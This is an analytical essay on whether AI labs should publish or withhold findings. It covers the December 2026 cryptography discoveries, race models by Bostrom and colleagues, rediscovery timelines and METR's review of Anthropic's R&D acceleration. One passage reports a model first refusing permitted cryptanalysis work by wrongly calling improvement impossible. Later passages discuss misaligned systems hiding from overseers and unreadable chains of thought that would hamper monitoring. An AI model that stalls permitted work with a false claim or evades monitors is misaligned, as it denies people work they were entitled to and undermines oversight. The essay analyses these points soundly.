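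Fixing a flaw also takes time. Suppose defenders start on the day of publication, work at a steady pace and finish in a year. On average, half the targets are open during that year, so publication leads to 0.3 expected successful attacks, against 0.2 under secrecy. In the second year publication leads to none, while secrecy still leads to 0.2. The two-year total is therefore lower with publication, at 0.3 against 0.4. A lab will withhold too much if it considers only the next few months, and will overlook the attacks that succeed before the fixes are finished if it considers only the final outcome.

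The calculation's weakest assumption is that fixing two thirds of the targets stops two thirds of the attacks. That is roughly true if attackers strike at random. But an attacker who can scan the internet for unprotected machines will go straight to them, so partial fixing achieves much less than the formula implies. The probabilities are also guesses in any real case. The formula is still useful, because two people who disagree about a paper can use it to find out whether they disagree about the attackers or about the speed of the fix.

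### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Finding C, the weakness in internet cryptography, is based on a real case. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that each company's researchers, working separately, had discovered flaws in part of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, so they have always existed. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

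On 2 December, before the labs had spoken publicly, ONCD, NSA, and CISA (the White House cyber director's office, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day the NSA called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Both descriptions can be true if the danger will take time to arrive, because replacing cryptography also takes years.

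Defenders can do a good deal without the details of the new weaknesses. They can already switch to post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and which the US adopted because quantum computers may one day break the older methods. OpenAI and Anthropic say that the new weaknesses do not affect these standards. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA told operators of sensitive government networks to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites widely use. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists further steps: taking an inventory of every place where a system depends on cryptography, requiring the new standards in purchases, and making sure that equipment can switch algorithms later. The NSA also wants operators to isolate and monitor any system that they can't upgrade immediately.

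The usual argument for publishing a flaw is weak for finding C. Somebody has to understand a software bug to write the patch, but an engineer can replace the old algorithm in finding C without knowing what was wrong with it.

The fix is also slow to spread. OpenAI and Anthropic know what they found and have plenty of money, and they still expect their own migrations to run into the first half of 2027, though they will finish their most critical systems earlier. Most organisations will take longer. In the worked example's terms, the share of fixed targets would stay close to zero for months after publication. Meanwhile, a mathematical attack is easy to pass on to anyone able to follow it.

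Defenders can't fix every vulnerable target after an attack is published. Intelligence agencies already collect encrypted traffic they can't read, hoping to decrypt it later. Switching to new cryptography protects future messages, but the agencies could still use a published attack on the old kind to decrypt what they have already recorded.

The case for secrecy weakens if attackers are close to finding the weakness themselves, and there is good evidence that some could be. Two companies found such weaknesses within months of each other. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had improved the best attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, in 60 hours for about $100,000. Experts had reviewed HAWK for more than two years without seeing the flaw, and the model's supervisor did not specialize in that kind of cryptography, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic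 says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. The US agencies expect criminals and hostile states to get similar AI capabilities.

This suggests that *g*, the share of attackers who would find the flaw anyway, is above zero and rising. Nobody outside the labs can quantify it, because the labs used unreleased models and won't say when they made the discoveries. Withholding the method is the better choice for now, but withholding it becomes less useful each time someone else gets a comparable model. The labs should therefore plan for the method to stay secret for months rather than decades.

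Secrecy also deprives defenders of useful information. In int08h's blog post on the episode, *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), an engineer asks what an attacker needs besides the public key. An attack that requires many signatures from one device calls for different priorities from one that works on any key. An organisation with a small security team and thousands of systems would like to know which to replace first. Cryptographers outside the labs would like to check whether related schemes share the weakness.

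Countries can disagree about who counts as a defender. The NSA, the first outside body to learn of the weakness, protects American networks but also breaks other countries' codes, so to a ministry in another country it was a possible attacker. *Chinese cybersecurity expert*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, makes the related complaint that a country without the best models has to defend itself on a timetable set abroad. The newspaper has political reasons for saying so, but the point also holds for America's allies. Shevlane and Dafoe's test can show that withholding a result reduces attacks overall without showing whether the right people were warned.

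### Results that the labs did publish

The HAWK attack clearly helped defenders more than attackers. It cut the work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of the scheme from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of roughly 67 million. HAWK was still a candidate in a US standards competition, and *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme. Attackers gained nothing because no deployed systems used it, and defenders avoided adopting a weak standard.

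Anthropic also published four papers on 30 November about lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. The main one describes a quantum algorithm that beats earlier attacks only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Before publishing, Anthropic gave drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government. A group of more than 20 cryptographers then judged that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards, and recommended continuing the move to them. The group also urged labs to report which systems had resisted attack and how hard they had tried to break them, according to thezvi's blog post *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Defenders need such negative results, from which attackers learn little beyond where not to look.

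Even this careful procedure went wrong. An Anthropic employee had posted the 283-page paper in a workshop's Slack channel on 15 November and asked people to share it only with close collaborators. CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic* reports that rumours grew until many people believed Anthropic had broken RSA-2048, a common encryption standard that the paper did not address. Corporate security teams had to investigate with few facts. Elliot Glazer, a critic whom thezvi quotes, called the weeks of secrecy shameful and unnecessary. He was right that this paper posed no practical danger. Anthropic could not be sure of that until outsiders had read it, but two weeks was a long time to expect excited experts to keep it secret.

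There is also a dispute over whether labs should look for such weaknesses at all. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). A few days earlier, The Information had reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break encryption.

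*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that caution about disclosure should not slow discovery, because no small group of labs, and no single country, can contain mathematical findings. Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, co-founded a company that sells encryption products. OpenAI and Anthropic cited her argument in their joint statement. The argument is strong for finding C, where a fix exists and early discovery gives people time to install it, but it would be much weaker for a search likely to produce an attack with no defence.

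### Whether the news gives away the method

Labs that withhold a method usually still announce that they have it. This compromise was fairly safe when a team of specialists needed several years to rediscover the method. If a capable model can rediscover it in days, the announcement may be most of what an attacker needs.

The December episode shows how much outsiders can infer about a withheld result. OpenAI and Anthropic named no algorithm, yet by 4 December most outsiders had concluded that it was P-256, a standard that browsers and websites use for secure connections. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, said a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, which to cryptographers may mean only that an attack is faster than it should be. Google and Mozilla announced plans to move away from it, and Chrome's team said that after 15 March 2027 the browser will stop trusting P-256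 keys from the authorities that vouch for websites.

None of this confirms the guess. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi pointed out that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its own list of approved methods a decade ago, so its absence from the new advice proves little. But if the guess is right, the defenders revealed which algorithm it was by defending themselves. They could hardly avoid this, because people need to know which algorithm to replace.

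An earlier leak was more careless. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's lattice paper, posted a hash of its title, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text. A hash can't be reversed, but anyone can guess a title, hash it and check for a match. Someone had recovered the title by the next morning, according to thezvi.

Knowing the target does not tell an attacker how to carry out the attack. How much it helps depends on why nobody had found the attack before. If the problem was difficult, learning that an attack exists helps little, because the problem is still just as hard. If people had not tried seriously because they expected to fail, learning that an attack exists removes that obstacle.

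A second result from Anthropic's July work suggests that expecting to fail holds back models as well as people. The company asked Mythos Preview to improve on the best attacks against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used encryption standard of its kind. The model at first refused, saying that further improvement was impossible. After a researcher encouraged it to look for new ideas, it worked for three days with only a few more prompts and found an attack 200 to 800 times better than the previous best. Reliable news that a weakness exists would presumably have the same effect as that encouragement.

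The news can also lower the expected cost of finding a weakness. Suppose a search costs $100,000, as each of Anthropic's did, and an attacker gives it a 2% chance of finding a weakness in some algorithm. A success would then cost $5 million on average. If a credible announcement raises the chance to 40%, the average cost drops to $250,000. These odds are invented, and the announcement is worth very little to attackers without a model good enough to succeed until such a model becomes available.

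No one has yet shown in public that a model rebuilt a withheld attack from the news alone. The separate discoveries at OpenAI and Anthropic could suggest that the leading labs don't need the hint, in which case the announcement mainly helps groups slightly behind them. Because the dates are secret, outsiders can't tell whether rumours about one lab's work encouraged the other.

Labs cannot rely on silence either, since rumours about RSA-2048 spread when no lab had announced anything. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) recommends patience during disclosure and notes that cryptographers design systems expecting algorithms to fail eventually. An organisation that can already swap algorithms quickly needs far less information from a lab. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* proposes short, dated statements that separate what is known, what must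 stay confidential, and what people should do. Such statements would have calmed the RSA rumours. When a deployed algorithm has a weakness, however, defenders most need to know what to replace, and telling them also shows attackers where to search.

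## Testing whether publication speeds up the race between labs

Finding A, the training method that halves the computing power needed to train a model, would mostly help other labs. Few criminals could afford a frontier training run even at half the price, but every frontier lab could use the method in its next model. Shevlane and Dafoe's test leaves out this benefit to rival labs.

A lab that publishes a finding gives up part of its lead, which matters to the public only if leads affect safety. Some writers think the leading lab needs its lead to have time to make a powerful system safe before a rival builds one. Others think labs hurry because they hope to win a lead, and would race less if no lab could keep its methods secret.

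### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for the first view in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He favoured it in the short term because any number of people can use an idea at almost no extra cost, so releasing it spreads existing techniques faster.

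Bostrom was less sure whether openness speeds up research over the following years. If a law or a norm made every company share its ideas, companies might invest less because they would earn less from their discoveries. They would still have some incentive to invest, because copying takes time, which gives the inventor a head start, and a company can give away an idea and sell something that goes with it. Labs would also waste less effort discovering the same things separately. Bostrom could not tell which effect would be larger. He thought a single lab that chose to publish more than suited its business would probably speed up progress, especially if it published theory or better processes, such as Finding A, since its choice would do little to weaken its rivals' incentives.

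Bostrom worried more about the gaps between labs than about the overall pace. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the developers, and more of them end up close to the front. Suppose a team needs six more months to build and test its safety controls after the rest of the system works, because the controls depend on the details of the finished system. A team with a long lead can stop to do that work, but a team with a rival just behind it may lose the lead to someone less careful if it stops. The more rivals there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without controls, and the harder it is for all of them to agree to wait.

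The same problem arises if safety makes a system worse at its job. If a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead could use it and stay ahead while looking for a faster safe system.

A closer race also has the advantage of making it less likely that a small group will monopolise advanced AI. Bostrom found this attractive, but he judged that on balance the political effects of a closer race would increase the risk of an existential catastrophe, because many independent powers find it harder to coordinate. He also doubted that rival AI systems would keep one another in check. Labs that build on the same published algorithms may all have the same flaw.

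Bostrom's conclusion depends on timing. If the dangerous stage is far away, anything a lab publishes now would have spread by then anyway, so early openness does little harm. A lab could therefore start open and close later, roughly as Sutskever had proposed to his colleagues at OpenAI. But Bostrom pointed out that a lab keeping the option of closing can't credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main reasons for wanting openness.

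### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how racing could make teams careless as they compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

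A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The paper calls *e* enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's ability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Doing so gives the follower a payoff of about *s* − Δ, against *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win, so the follower gains by cutting safety whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, the highest level at which the follower gains nothing by cutting safety to win, or full safety if Δ is at least as large as *e*. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if the lead is 0.5 and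 75% if the lead is 0.25.

The model doesn't include publication, but its formula is still useful for finding A. Publishing a method would shrink the lead, Δ. It might also reduce enmity, *e*, since Armstrong and colleagues list sharing discoveries among the ways to build trust between teams. If publication halves a lead of 0.5 and lowers enmity from 1 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to about 0.31. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to about 0.63. In this model, sharing makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. A lab defending publication on these grounds needs a reason to think its rivals would become that much friendlier, and one paper about a training method seems unlikely to have that effect.

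The paper's most surprising result concerns what the teams know. The table gives the chance of disaster from its formulas with *μ* = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows anyone's ability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
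| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A team that knows only its own ability cuts corners when that ability is low. The most able team still wins, so the danger is greatest when every team is weak. When all abilities are public, even a strong leader cuts corners if the next team is close. Knowing rivals' progress can therefore raise the risk even if no one learns a new method. OpenAI, for example, gave rivals this kind of knowledge when it published its perplexity curve.

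This result is a weak reason for labs to hide their progress. The ranking of the last two columns can reverse when enmity and *μ* are both low. The model also leaves out agreements between labs, and by the paper's own account, secrecy makes trust harder to build. Frontier labs also sell access to their models, so rivals can test them on release day. The real race is therefore already fairly close to the last column, except for unreleased models.

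### If every lab shares at once

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project reach the opposite conclusion from Bostrom's. They recommend total research transparency, under which everyone could immediately see nearly all frontier AI research, though not model weights. They argue that a company's main advantage over competitors is its algorithmic secrets, so it has a strong incentive to race for more of them. If every new algorithm became public immediately, a company would gain little by finding one first.

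Their example is the readable chain of thought. A model that reasoned in an internal form nobody could read might be more capable, so each company has a reason to research such models, if only because a competitor may be doing so. If all research were visible, a company could see that nobody else was trying. If it went ahead anyway, its model would be harder to monitor and its competitors would immediately share the advantage. Showing the research only to government auditors would not have this effect, because the company could keep the advantage. It would even have a reason to persuade the auditors that the new kind of model was safe.

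Bostrom anticipated part of this when he suggested that labs would have less motive to put speed ahead of safety if they expected to share in the benefits of AI even after losing the race. He also worried that compulsory sharing would reduce investment in research, but the forecasters see less investment in new algorithms as a benefit.

The forecasters' argument is about a rule that binds every lab, so it gives little support for one lab publishing finding A alone. That lab would lose its secret while its rivals kept theirs, and every lab would still gain by finding the next secret. The forecasters propose transparency as part of a US-China agreement that would limit the pace of AI progress and let each government verify how the other uses its computing power. Without those limits, labs with identical algorithms could still race for chips and data.

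Sharing everything would also help anyone running a secret project outside the agreement. The forecasters guess, very roughly, that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, compared with 14% if researchers worked inside sealed data centres. They accept this leakage because they fear bad regulation more than covert projects. Someone who thinks a covert project could win the race should reject their conclusion, even if the forecasters are right about incentives.

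### What finding A is worth

The computing power that a method saves can be expressed as months of progress. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, roughly the pace that the research group Epoch AI estimated for language models in 2024, then a method that halves it is worth 12 × log 2 / log 3, or about 7.6 months of progress. The same saving is worth 12 months if methods improve twofold a year and 3.8 months if they improve ninefold.

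Whether a lab still leads after giving up these months by publishing depends partly on how many chips its rivals have. Suppose the inventor of finding A has 100 units of computing power and its rival has 150. While the method is secret, the inventor can train as if it had 200 units, which puts it about three months ahead at the threefold pace. After publication, the rival can train as if it had 300, and the inventor is more than four months behind. If the inventor had 150 units and the rival 100, the inventor would still lead after publication, but its advantage would fall from threefold to 1.5-fold.

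Publication thus tends to make a lab's position in the race depend on its chips. Bostrom thought this would give more influence to people and governments who are already powerful, because money buys chips and governments can partly control them. He saw an exception if many groups already have enough hardware and only one idea is missing. A small group could then win the race by adding that idea to everyone's published work.

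Both sides of the argument therefore depend on secrets explaining much of the difference between labs. If chips explain nearly all of it, publishing finding A would hardly make the race closer, and compulsory sharing would hardly make it less intense.

Both also depend on a large prize for coming first, which in Armstrong and colleagues' terms means enmity well above zero. If advanced AI turns out to be an ordinary product with several successful sellers, a lab that arrives three months late loses some customers, and the leader has little reason to take large risks to avoid falling behind. If AI research speeds itself up, as in the example where the advantage from a three-month lead grows from 1.4-fold to sixfold, coming first could be worth far more.

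The size of the lead matters as well. If a lab pauses for Bostrom's six months of safety work and its rival doesn't stop, a four-month lead is too short whether or not the lab publishes. A lab that leads by two years can publish finding A, lose 7.6 months of its lead and still have time to pause. Publication removes the option to pause only for a lab whose lead, with the method still secret, is between 6 and 13.6 months. A shorter pause would move this range down, but publication would still not affect whether labs outside the range could pause.

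All of this assumes the leading lab would use its lead for safety. A lab that uses the extra months to build an even more capable model makes the public no safer, and outsiders can't easily tell in advance what a lab will do.

### How long a method stays secret

Finding A is worth 7.6 months only while rivals lack it. If they would rediscover it after four months, keeping it secret for longer gives the lab no further protection against them. The table shows how many months the inventor has the method to itself, ignoring the time rivals need to put a published method to work.

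| When the lab publishes | Rivals would rediscover it in 4 months | Rivals would need 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0 | 0 |
| After 2 months | 2 | 2 |
| After 6 months | 4 | 6 |
| Never | 4 | 12 |

When rivals rediscover a method after four months, a six-month embargo protects the lab's lead as well as permanent secrecy would. The paper comes out two months after rivals have the method, so publishing it doesn't set the lab back in the race, and everyone else can read it. The lab would need a reason other than the race to withhold it.

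In practice, a lab won't know how long its rivals would take to rediscover a result. If it considers four months and twelve months equally likely, a six-month embargo provides five months of exclusive use on average, and permanent secrecy provides eight. The strongest rival may also need only four months while a weaker one needs eighteen, so a paper released after six months would give the strongest nothing new but save the weaker one a year. That could bring another competitor near the front, and in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, an extra team raises the risk.

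A lab can also keep part of its lead after rivals learn its method. Suppose finding A speeds up the inventor's research by 20%, because the lab can run more experiments on the same chips. If only that lab uses the method for four months, it does 4.8 months of work in that time, and the extra 0.8 months of lead remain after rivals adopt the method. If the lab publishes at once and rivals need a month to adopt it, only 0.2 months remain. The difference is small at a 20% speed-up, but it grows if AI does most of the research and each discovery makes the next one come sooner.

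The best-known evidence on rediscovery comes from OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI released a preview in September 2024, said it had used reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers), and kept the details secret. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model about ten weeks later. In January 2025, a little over four months after the o1 preview, it released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on mathematics and coding tests, and published the method. Moonshot published a report on a similar model in the same week. Two labs succeeding at about the same time is less likely to be luck than one, and suggests that other labs could find the method once they knew the general approach.

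Four months is probably too short an estimate of how long the method stayed secret, because it counts from when OpenAI announced the model, not from when its researchers found the method. If Kokotajlo is right that three to nine months usually pass between a new capability and its announcement, OpenAI had the idea to itself for about seven to thirteen months. The announcement also helped rivals by telling them that the approach worked and roughly what it was. And people remember o1 because its rivals matched it. If some lab has kept a method secret for three years, outsiders can't count it.

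The gap between countries' models is another rough guide. Early in 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. Most leading Chinese models have open weights, so the gap between the best closed and open models is similar. The American lead has probably shrunk since, because Chinese start-ups made significant progress in catching up in the summer of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

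The gap between models doesn't measure how long a lab's methods stay secret, though. A lab can match a rival's model with different methods, by using more chips, or by training on the rival model's answers. A lab that sells access to its model can therefore lose part of its lead even while its methods stay secret.

These estimates suggest that a leading lab's methods give it an advantage of months rather than years, which makes Bostrom's point about timing more precise. If rivals would have the method in four months anyway, publishing it today can tighten the race only over those four months, apart from any advantage that compounds. People should therefore worry about finding A if they think the dangerous stage has begun, but not much if they think it is two years away.

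It also weakens the claim that secrecy gives the leader time to pause. A seven-month lead is near the bottom of the range in which publishing finding A would rule out a six-month pause, and the leading American labs are probably closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals. A lab with a rival two or three months behind can't pause for six months without an agreement with that rival, however well it keeps its secrets.

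### METR's look inside Anthropic

Whether the dangerous stage has begun depends a good deal on how fast labs are improving, and until recently outsiders had to infer this from released models. Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees, and Anthropic let it see benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and internal documents.

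METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have risen on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes these findings at length. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

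METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but it had revised its view of the bottlenecks several times as more data came in and was not confident in the latest one.

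The doubling is less certain than the headline figure suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers, which are easier to train on than most real work. Staff interviews and surveys also indicate a speedup, so the direction seems well supported, though employees tend to overrate how much a tool helps them.

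If methods for saving computing power have sped up by the same factor, they now make two years of progress in one, improving ninefold a year instead of threefold. METR did not publish a figure for this, so it is only an illustration. Finding A would then be worth 3.8 months of progress instead of 7.6, and an embargo of fixed length would cover twice as much progress as before.

The assessment is an example of a lab choosing what to publish. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had meant to cut confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions and to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and which findings depended on that evidence.

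Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he said that details of what drives the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about.

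This is Bostrom's argument applied to a real document, and it is fair for some of the evidence. An account of which AI-assisted steps saved the most time would show rivals what to copy, and at a lab where AI drives most of the speed-up, it might be worth more to a rival than finding A. The argument is weaker for evidence on bottlenecks. If Anthropic has reason to think that progress will or won't stall next year, governments need to know, and a bare answer would reveal fewer methods to rivals than a full analysis would. McCandlish's two reasons also support the same redactions, so a reader can't tell how many Anthropic would have made if no money were at stake.

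The published part also affects the race, because rivals now know that Anthropic is moving at about twice its old speed, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model this kind of knowledge makes racing worse. But the public would have learned much less without it. As thezvi explains, the scores of released models alone fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace. The acceleration shows up only when the unreleased models are included. The figure seems well worth publishing, since competitors of this size could presumably guess from AI's effect on their own research that it was speeding up Anthropic's.

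Evidence that is too useful to rivals to publish can still be shared privately with others. thezvi wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. That would do little to narrow the lead, provided the report did not leak, and would let someone other than METR and Anthropic check the conclusions.

The episode also bears on whether leading labs use their leads for safety. In September 2026, while METR was studying Anthropic's acceleration, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. His call could be sincere even as the company accelerated. A company may want everyone to slow down and still think it dangerous to slow down alone, which is the situation Bostrom described.

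### Rivalry between states

Governments have begun to treat methods as national assets. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to its list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register any transfer of the listed technologies in advance.

The commerce ministry's (MOFCOM's) draft would require companies to get licences to export source code, architecture designs and techniques for more efficient training, as well as model weights, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Finding A is one of those training techniques. The rule would apply to the core technology of models that used at least 10^26 operations in training, have at least 2 trillion parameters, or rank in the world's top ten on some measure.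 By 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the threshold for training operations, and the largest had used about 2 × 10^25. Four had passed the parameter threshold.

China's proposed AI export controls would not cover technology that companies had already made public through open-source releases or academic publications, a ministry spokesperson said, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. This gives a Chinese lab a reason to publish early, because a method released before the list becomes final would be exempt, while releasing it later may require permission. ChinaTalk notes the same incentive to rush out large models.

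It is harder to predict whether labs will release later discoveries. The registration form asks about exports without a contract, and ChinaTalk thinks this may refer to open-source releases. The ministry has promised automatic licences for open-source development, so labs could probably keep releasing work after registering it. But the government would know about each release beforehand, and it could later refuse licences that it grants automatically this year. The ministry's stated reasons include keeping AI under human control and keeping automated hacking tools away from hostile groups. American labs give similar reasons for their secrecy.

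The draft matters to an American lab deciding whether to publish finding A. So far, Chinese labs have published many of their methods, because openness wins trust and users for companies that are behind, while the leading American labs have read those papers and published less of their own. If Beijing's controls end this openness, each country will keep more secrets from the other, and a lab that publishes alone will give up more and get less in return.

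Publishing finding A would also let a Chinese lab achieve with 2 × 10^25 operations what used to take 4 × 10^25, which would partly make up for the chips that American export rules keep out of its reach. But the American inventor already uses the method, so once both labs have it, the gap between them again depends on chips and on each lab's other secrets. A large American advantage in computing power can therefore give some comfort to an official who fears being overtaken, but not to one who fears what a Chinese model could do to American networks, because that depends on how capable the Chinese model is, however far ahead the American one may be.

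## What the public gains from seeing the research

Published research helps attackers and rival labs, but it also reaches academics, regulators, judges and the citizens who will live with what the labs build. Their gain is harder to quantify than a lab's lead. The case that they benefit rests on arguments about secrecy and on a few episodes in which an outsider examined a lab's work and found a fault.

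### Checking what labs claim

Kokotajlo used to think that openness about AGI was bad for humanity, because it would lead to a race that the least careful developer would win. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he explains why he changed his mind. He now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can no matter what a lab announces, and that China's government will learn what is going on even if the American public doesn't.

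Kokotajlo guesses that a lab usually has a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. At twice the earlier pace, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, that gap would hide progress that used to take six to eighteen months. He also expects the gap to grow, because a lab's leaders will fear a public backlash, competitors, and officials who might shut them down, and because automated research will leave fewer employees who need to know. He predicts that a few dozen people would then have to work out whether the newest systems are trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to dismiss.

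Kokotajlo fears these people will miss misalignment, meaning that an AI has goals its makers did not intend. Some misaligned systems behave badly openly, and engineers can correct them. But a system more capable than its overseers might try to stop them from noticing, and it would need to succeed only once. Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it would not. Kokotajlo expects a secret AGI project to face equally serious questions with fewer calculations to settle them.

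He accepts that openness lets bad actors learn some things sooner, but thinks project leaders will exaggerate the harm. The Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, while Stalin's spies kept him better informed than Congress was. This comparison supports telling the public what a foreign intelligence service already knows, but it is a much weaker reason to let groups without spies learn the same things.

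Outside reviewers have already found problems in a lab's assessment of its own risks. In May METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI doing AI research, and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had drawn on a staff survey about using the model, which METR thought offered little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, wording and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research considerably before automating it completely.

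In its November work, METR concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers of the public documents had no way to find this, but METR had also seen the private version and other internal data.

METR also identified evidence that would have misled people in the opposite direction. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain doesn't translate into the same gain for a company.

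None of these checks required Anthropic to publish its methods, but if a lab gives access to only one evaluator, even a good one, nobody else can check the evaluator's work. Because of Anthropic's redactions, the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal, as METR acknowledged. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret some of the data, and a second team with the same data might have read it differently.

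### More people on the hard problems

Kokotajlo guesses that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to studying the newest models for signs of misalignment, to alignment research (finding ways to give AI the goals its makers intend), and to analysing safety cases (developers' documents arguing that their systems are safe enough). Many people with the right skills work at universities, nonprofits or labs well behind the frontier, where they can't see the latest models or evidence.

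*Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), by the directors of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, argues more broadly that open science is a public good that speeds up innovation, saves people from duplicating each other's work, and built modern AI. In the 1980s, researchers openly shared backpropagation, the method that neural networks use to learn from their errors. University groups later made deep learning work for speech and images. Shared datasets such as ImageNet let everyone measure progress on the same pictures, and free software let students use the newest techniques. The students then took their skills to companies.

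Now that labs publish less, the directors want universities to pool computing power, data and staff in large research centres that keep publishing. They also worry that universities lack the chips, data and engineers to teach enough people how to build large models. They see the pay packages of $100 million or more that companies have reportedly offered leading researchers as a sign of this problem.

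They run a university institute and would benefit from the money they are asking for, but their history is sound. Nearly everything on their list made AI more capable, though, so a reader who thinks AI is advancing too fast could use the same list to argue against sharing research. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's July 2026 plan did so, writing that labs had freely shared the transformer and most of the breakthroughs before it, and that criminal penalties for passing on new methods would slow the field down. AI Futures Project staff replied that such restrictions would have some benefits but would probably make it harder for the public to assess AI risks and safety cases. They were open to the idea if someone found a way to reduce that harm.

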